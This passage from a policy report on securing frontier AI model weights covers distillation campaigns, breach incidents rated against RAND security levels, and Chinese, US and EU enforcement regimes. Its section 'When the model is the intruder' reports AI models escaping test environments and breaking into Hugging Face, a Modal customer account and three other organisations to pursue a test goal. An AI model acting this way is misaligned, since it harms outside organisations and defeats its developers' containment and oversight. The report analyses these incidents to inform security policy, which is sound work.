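A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities as a customer, by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely do it to their own models. In Senate testimony in April 2026, Toner (2026) said that Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger ones and that academics distil commercial models for research. The technique became controversial because of how some Chinese companies allegedly got the answers.

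Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. Just Security considers these campaigns adversarial because they used fake accounts and deliberately evaded defences. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation in an April memo to federal agencies. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

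In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory about these campaigns. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The companies allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies, and switched routes when a developer blocked one. They allegedly also collected the models' written reasoning, which teaches a student model more than the final answers do. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, Moonshot drew on 18 American models.

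The American companies compete with the firms they accuse and, as CyberScoop points out, face lawsuits themselves for training on other people's work. The agencies have less commercial interest but do have a political one. The accusations are still broadly plausible because distillation is cheap and works, but it is much harder to establish how much of any Chinese model's ability came from it.

Security levels for weights do little to stop this kind of campaign. If each of the 16 million answers were 1,000 tokens long, they would total 16 billion tokens, or about 64 gigabytes of text. That is within RAND's SL4 limit, which would let 100 gigabytes a year leave the machines that hold a 2-terabyte model. Rinberg and colleagues' method of rerunning answers to look for hidden data would find nothing, since every answer is genuine. Limits on each customer would not help much either, because 16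 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 each. At $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $240,000, well under RAND's $1 million budget for an OC3 operation.

A distilled model is less useful to an attacker than stolen weights. The distiller must still train its own model, which learns only from the original's responses and gains little from questions the original refused to answer. Someone who steals the weights has the full model and can remove its refusals. But Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so the original's general abilities may spread without them.

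Developers can respond to distillation by checking who their customers are, sharing information about suspicious accounts, and hiding the model's reasoning. These measures belong in rules for selling access to a model, and honest customers would bear part of the burden. Distillation also affects which models are worth the expense of strict weight security. If a rival can buy much of a released model's ability for the price of a house, securing its weights protects less than it appears to. An outsider can't collect answers from a model that only the developer's staff can use, and so must steal either the weights or the techniques.

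### When the model is the intruder

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company reported no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the intrusion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

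OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately relaxed. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unreported flaw and attacked Hugging Face to pursue the test's goal. Before the attack, they also got into a customer's account on Modal, a cloud platform, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

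Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The earliest dated from April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins. A misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left the models connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*. One security executive called the incidents at both companies "preventable security mistakes".

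That description is fair to Anthropic but less fair to OpenAI, whose barrier failed because of a flaw its defenders didn't know about. Still, a developer testing a model's hacking ability should expect the model to find such a flaw. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is roughly one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that runs that many tests every few months would have several incidents a year. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Many of these were probably trivial.

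None of these models is known to have taken its own weights, but the usual defences against insiders work poorly against models. Interviews and background checks don't apply, thousands of copies can work at the same time, and a new version replaces the one the company had learned to trust. Limits on what an account can do still work, provided a human has to approve any action involving the weights.

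The test machines are also easy to leave out of a graded scheme. A model can run on one set of servers and send commands to another, so the machine where it attempts its hacking exercise may hold no weights. A rule that grades systems by whether they store weights could put that machine at the lowest level. It would be safer to grade a test environment by the abilities of the model working in it, including those the test is meant to discover.

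According to *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026), OpenAI responded partly by expanding its monitoring, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. In 30 minutes, a connection of one gigabit a second can carry 225 gigabytes, which is more than a tenth of a 2-terabyte model and enough to be useful, while a connection of one megabit a second can carry 225 megabytes. A 30-minute alert therefore protects weights only if something else keeps the connection slow.

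### Which levels would have helped

RAND has not rated these incidents, so the classes and levels below are estimates based on public accounts. Several incidents affected systems that held no weights. For these, the table gives the level whose controls would have helped if the developer had applied them to those systems.

| Incident | Attacker class | Way in | What got out or was exposed | Lowest level with suitable controls |
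|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Probably OC3, with authorised access | Copy shared by Meta | Full weights | SL3 |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | OC1 or OC2, by OpenAI's account | Not public | Staff discussions of designs | Probably SL2, applied to the forum |
| Google engineer, 2022–23 | OC3, insider | Own work access | Over 2,000 pages on chips and software | SL3, applied to documents |
| Mistral model leak, 2024 | OC3, customer's employee | Copy held by the customer | Compressed weights of an old model | SL3 |
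| Claude Code, 2026 | None | Packaging error | About 500,000 lines of code | None |
| Mistral code theft, 2026 | OC2 or OC3, criminals | Contaminated software kit | 450 repositories | SL3, applied to source code |
| OpenAI's models, July 2026 | AI models with an insider's position | Unknown flaw in the test environment | Hugging Face datasets and credentials | SL5 draft, applied to test machines |
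| Anthropic's models, 2026 | AI models with an insider's position | Test machines left online | Systems at three organisations | None |
| Cathedral, 2026 | OC2, with AI agents | Third-party software | Salary records, messages, customer details | SL2, applied to business systems |
| OpenAI engineer, 2026 (alleged) | OC3, insider | Hidden recording device | Not public | None |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | OC3, criminals | Internal credentials, then a cloud provider | Unfinished models, datasets, secrets | SL2 for the first breach, SL3 for the second |
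| Distillation, since 2024 | OC3 or above | Customer accounts | Models' answers | None |

SL2 might have stopped three of the twelve incidents: the forum intrusion, Cathedral's entry and the first Fireworks breach. The hardware security keys it requires make a stolen password much less useful, and the outside testing it requires could have found Cathedral's route before Cathedral did. SL1 alone would probably have stopped none of them, unless the forum's intruder was an amateur.

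SL3 would have helped with four more incidents, mainly because it is the first level that restricts people with legitimate access. But Meta and Mistral could not have met it while sharing the files. A regulator would have had to forbid the sharing or hold each recipient to the same level as the developer. Google could not have fully applied SL3's limits to its documents, since engineers have to read designs to work on them. Alarms for bulk copying and for uploads to personal accounts would have been more practical.

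Preventing two of the five remaining incidents required only checking whether a test machine was online in one case, and whether a software package contained private code in the other. Neither mistake involved the weights, so a developer could have made both while fully meeting any of RAND's levels. The recording device falls under the levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up for research secrets, which do cover eavesdropping.

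Judging by these incidents, the cheapest improvement for a frontier developer is to apply SL2 to its whole company, including the chat system, payroll software and test machines, though this would not help stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the weights.

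## What makes a level binding

A required level changes an owner's behaviour only if ignoring it costs more than meeting it. Chinese police can fine owners who neglect MLPS, but the fines have usually been small. American agencies face no fines, but defence contractors can lose their contracts and be sued. Of the AI rules in force, only the European Union's allow fines large enough to matter to a frontier developer, but they do not specify a protection level.

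### Fines under China's Cybersecurity Law

Under the 2017 law, police who found an ungraded or untested system gave the owner a warning and an order to put it right. They could fine the owner only if it refused or if harm had followed. The revision in force since 1 January 2026 removes that restriction and raises the limits:

| What happened | 2017 law | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner neglected its MLPS duties | Warning | Warning, and possibly a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan |
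| It refused to correct the fault, or harm followed | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| The neglect led to a large data leak or similar harm | No separate fine | 500,000 to 2 million yuan |
| Critical infrastructure lost its main functions | Up to 1 million yuan | 2 million to 10 million yuan |

Responsible managers and staff can now face fines of up to 1 million yuan each. 方禹 (2026), an adviser at the law firm King & Wood, lists the tenfold rise in fines for critical infrastructure and the new penalty for large leaks among the main changes.

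An owner that skips its yearly test may still save money on a first offence. The maximum first fine is 50,000 yuan, while the Haikou administration was willing to pay up to 80,000 yuan for one Level 3 assessment. A 2 million yuan fine for a large leak would pay for 25 such assessments. The revised law therefore mainly puts pressure on owners who expect to be breached, and many owners probably don't expect that.

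Early enforcement could be mild. In 2017 police in Shantou gave a technology company a warning for not testing its Level 3 system since 2015. Also in 2017, police in Yibin fined a teacher-training centre 10,000 yuan, and its legal representative 5,000, after hackers broke into a website that the centre had not protected as MLPS required. Penalties under other laws could be much larger. In 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, mostly for how it handled personal data.

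Many companies have still not implemented MLPS, according to a February 2026 guide that a Beijing law firm wrote for JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. The firm expects stricter enforcement, though it also sells compliance advice. The guide also describes rules, in force since November 2025, that require most operators to report a leak affecting a million people within four hours and one affecting ten million within one hour. An operator that had reasonable safeguards, followed its emergency plan and reported on time can get a reduced penalty or none, so it has more reason to admit a breach than it would if the rules only imposed fines.

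MLPS already binds Chinese AI developers, because any company that runs a network must grade it. The revised law's new article on AI sets out principles for the state but places no direct duties on companies. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has an appendix on grading AI risks, but the framework is only guidance. For now, a Chinese developer that protected its weights badly would face the same schedule of fines as other network operators, such as hospitals.

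### Lost contracts and lawsuits in the United States

White House policy forbids federal agencies to run a system without an authorisation. The only way to enforce that strictly is to switch the system off. In 2014, OPM's director refused to switch off systems that lacked authorisation because the agency needed them for its daily work. She resigned in July 2015, a day after OPM announced the theft of the background files. Officials rarely lose their jobs over an expired authorisation, although they can over a breach.

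The threat against contractors is easier to carry out. Under CMMC, a contracting officer may not award a contract to a bidder that lacks the required level. The firm loses the sale, and the Pentagon buys from another supplier. If a firm's yearly statement of compliance is false, the government can sue under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. Employees and other insiders can also bring the case and keep a share of any money recovered.

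MORSECORP, the contractor whose reported score was 246 points too high, settled such a case in March 2025 for $4.6 million, about 40 times what the Pentagon expects Level 2 certification to cost. The whistleblower received $851,000. Two months later, Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses paid $8.4 million over allegations that an internal system used for defence work lacked required controls.

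False Claims Act cases depend on an insider who knows the truth and has a reason to tell it. Frontier developers have many such people, but the law applies only when the government is paying, so a company that misled its subscribers about weight security would owe the government nothing under it.

### Europe's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to protect the riskiest general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine is $600 million, six times the cost of the 200-person security team estimated earlier for SL3. The Commission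 can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, but this would not protect weights stored on a server elsewhere.

Signing the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final July 2025 version dropped that minimum and asks each company to define a "security goal" that specifies which attackers it means to stop. The goal must cover both insiders and non-state outside attackers.

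The Code's requirement is roughly equivalent to SL3, and a company cannot choose to defend only against amateurs. But each company writes its own security goal, and the Code does not specify how skilled an insider it must defend against. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders satisfies the Code. The Commission will have to decide this when it reviews the companies' frameworks, and whatever it accepts will become the European level in practice.

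The Code lists measures, such as keeping a register of every device that holds the weights, and a company that skips a measure must achieve the same aim another way. Under the Code, signatories should also report a theft of weights within about five days of learning of it.

Companies could meet the paperwork requirement without doing much else. METR (2025) released a sample framework, drawn mainly from the Code, with example wording and blanks for a company to fill in, but said it does not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

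### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a set amount of computing. They must publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights, and they must not mislead the public about whether they follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to resemble California's law, takes effect in January 2027. It allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

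These laws hold a company to its own promises, much as the False Claims Act does, so a company that promises little faces little risk of a penalty. A company that promised SL3 but did not hire the staff for it might save $100 million a year and pay a $1 million fine. The public embarrassment would probably cost it more than the fine.

California's reporting rule also has a gap. A developer must report a theft of weights to the state's emergency office only if it results in death or injury. A foreign service that quietly copied a model would cause neither at first, so the law might not require the developer to tell the state. Europe's five-day rule has no such condition. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. If so, this condition is worth correcting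 before other states copy it.

### Federal rules and bills

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, comes closest to a graded scheme for AI. It directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering insiders, suppliers, tampering and theft, with the most capable systems first. The department may build it as an extension of CMMC. Congress asked for a progress report by June 2026 but set no compliance date for suppliers, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a framework yet. The act binds only the Pentagon until the department writes a framework into its contracts.

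The White House has been working without a statute. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the administration had decided not to publish the framework it uses. That month five senators complained about its "opaque standards" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force led by the Director of National Intelligence. The force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline, or whether the auditors would look at weight security.

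Informal pressure can work because few companies want to quarrel with the government that reviews their next release. But a developer can't build towards a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the government applied it fairly.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give federal power a legal basis. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft in September would have overridden those laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged senators to keep state laws and to have the government, not the companies, set the standards.

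Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a model is released, which would not prevent someone from stealing the weights earlier. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would have government evaluators test models before the developer uses them, even internally. This would leave the training run uncovered unless the evaluators stationed inside the company are allowed to check it. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on licensed outside verifiers and has no binding federal safety standards, so each verifier would have to decide how well the weights must be protected.

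None of these bills is law. Democrats will take control of both houses in January, with 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This improves the chances of some federal rule, but it is still unclear which rule would pass.

### The hazard-level proposal

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026 without a named author, is a policy outline, not a bill. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly write hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them with a plan for putting them into effect.

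The protection schemes that AI security levels borrow from are enforced in different ways. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, and it can fine contractors that break its safety rules. The biosafety levels are official guidance, which laboratories follow mainly because funders require it, though a separate law makes laboratories holding the most dangerous pathogens register and accept inspections. Levels can therefore work without being law if something the owner needs, such as funding, depends on following them.

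The AI proposal is weakest on enforcement. The only sanction it details is civil liability for companies that hide serious risks, recklessly ignore warnings or misrepresent their systems, and this applies to AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. If a developer that doesn't supply such missions fell short of the protection its hazard level requires, the examiners would find out, but the proposal does not explain what they could do about it. The hazard would also be harder to measure than in a nuclear store, where inspectors can weigh the plutonium.

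The instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | Duty that bears on weights | Status in December 2026 | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Adequate protection; signatories set a security goal | In force, with fines possible since August | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a security framework | In force | $1 million per violation |
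| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | From January 2027 | $3 million for repeat violations |
| US defence act for 2026 | The Pentagon writes a framework for its suppliers | Law, but no date for suppliers | Probably lost contracts |
| SAFE AI Act | Government-set safety standards | Discussion draft | Blocked release |
| MONITOR Act | Licence before release | Bill | No licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Review by licensed verifiers | Bill | Blocked release |
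| Hazard-level proposal | Safeguards for each level, checked by resident examiners | Policy outline | Liability, for defence AI only |

### Procurement against statute

A government can change what it buys without waiting for legislators, so reformers often favour procurement, but it is not always faster than legislation. FedRAMP granted its first authorisation a year after the White House budget office created it, and ran for eleven years before Congress put it into statute. CMMC needed two formal rules and nearly six years to reach contracts, whereas California's law took effect three months after it was signed.

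How soon a rule can take effect seems to depend more on what it requires than on how it is imposed. A duty to publish a document can start almost at once, but a duty to pass an outside test has to wait for a standard, a method and trained assessors, whoever imposes it.

Procurement is also limited by how much the government buys. According to the hazard-level proposal, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million on bringing in commercial AI in 2025. Even if one company had received all of it, the total would be about 6 per cent of the yearly spending that puts a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top class. Business on that scale might persuade a company to pay for an SL3 security team, but no company would build an SL5 site for it. Contracts could grow a great deal, and a developer that wants its models on classified networks has to accept government security there anyway. But only a statute can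 require every developer to protect the copies that serve the public.

### When nearly everyone falls short

Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so if a law required SL4 next month, probably no frontier developer would comply. A regulator would then have to stop the leading companies' work or let them continue. OPM's history suggests it would let them continue, which would make every later deadline look negotiable.

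The Pentagon had this problem with its contractors. It responded by phasing in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) and giving firms that nearly pass 180 days to close the remaining gaps. This works because the list of requirements that firms cannot defer is short and the extension ends on a fixed date.

A regulator of weights could do the same, and could restrict growth instead of existing services. A developer below its required level might be allowed to keep running its current model but barred from starting to train a stronger one, or from copying the weights to a new data centre, until it passed. This penalty is severe enough to matter and, judging by Anthropic's six-week delay, mild enough for a regulator to use.

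Audits can make a level binding only once there are assessors to carry them out. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because its audits and procurement gate rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. It described creating them as "a multi-year build" that the blueprint compresses into single sentences. The White House's 31 December deadline has the same problem, because companies can hire auditors in a month but those auditors will have few standards to audit against.

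Waiting until everything is ready is no better, because most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law, and Astra took less time than that to reach OpenAI's revised Critical cyber threshold. SAFE would cover some of the gap by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately.

### Keeping the levels current

National baselines change slowly, through official revisions. China published its MLPS baseline in 2008 and replaced it in 2019. NIST issued a new revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but CMMC still tests contractors against the 2020 version because the Pentagon's rule specifies it. This gives contractors a stable target, but it also shows attackers which newer controls the government does not yet require.

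One US rule stays current without being amended. Since November 2021, CISA has kept a public list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using, and federal civilian agencies must fix each new entry by a set date, usually within two weeks. CISA updates the list almost weekly.

Weight security could divide the work in a similar way. The law would state the attacker each level must stop, which changes slowly. A technical agency would keep the list of measures, and could add one within weeks if, say, amateurs with AI tools began finding unknown flaws reliably. Developers would object that the requirements keep changing, and the objection would be fair for buildings and chips, which take years to replace. The agency could fix those requirements for several years and quickly update only the ones for software, access and monitoring. The hazard-level proposal gives the agencies six months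 to publish the levels but assigns nobody to revise them.

OpenAI seems to accept the need for revision in principle. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen them as AI becomes more capable. It also proposes security duties for both the companies that train models and those that host them. Duties for hosts would have mattered in the Fireworks breach, where the stolen files belonged to the host's customers.

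### Moving the risk abroad

A strict rule in one country may lead companies to move their weights to another. How easily they can avoid the rule depends on what it covers. MLPS covers networks in China, so a company can avoid it by running a system abroad. Europe's rules cover models sold in the European market, wherever the developer is based. A company could avoid them by not selling there, but Europeans would then lose the service and the weights would be no safer. CMMC covers information, and a contractor must pass the requirement on to every subcontractor that receives that information.

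The best approach for weights is to make the developer responsible for protecting every copy, because that duty still applies when a copy moves. Developers rent computing from many providers, and the cheapest new capacity may be in a country with weak rules. Chinese developers that publish their weights are outside any such rule, whichever country writes it, but published weights don't need protection from theft.

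In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that attached security levels to exports. It restricted transfers of the most capable closed weights and asked favoured foreign data-centre operators to meet standards such as the FedRAMP High baseline. The next administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. The rule might have worked, because the operators wanted American chips and the government could refuse to license them.

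Enforcement abroad would have been the hard part. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, helped to supply restricted chips to China. Inspectors who are allowed into a warehouse can count the chips, but they might count every machine in the building and still miss a copy of the weights, which fits on a single disk.
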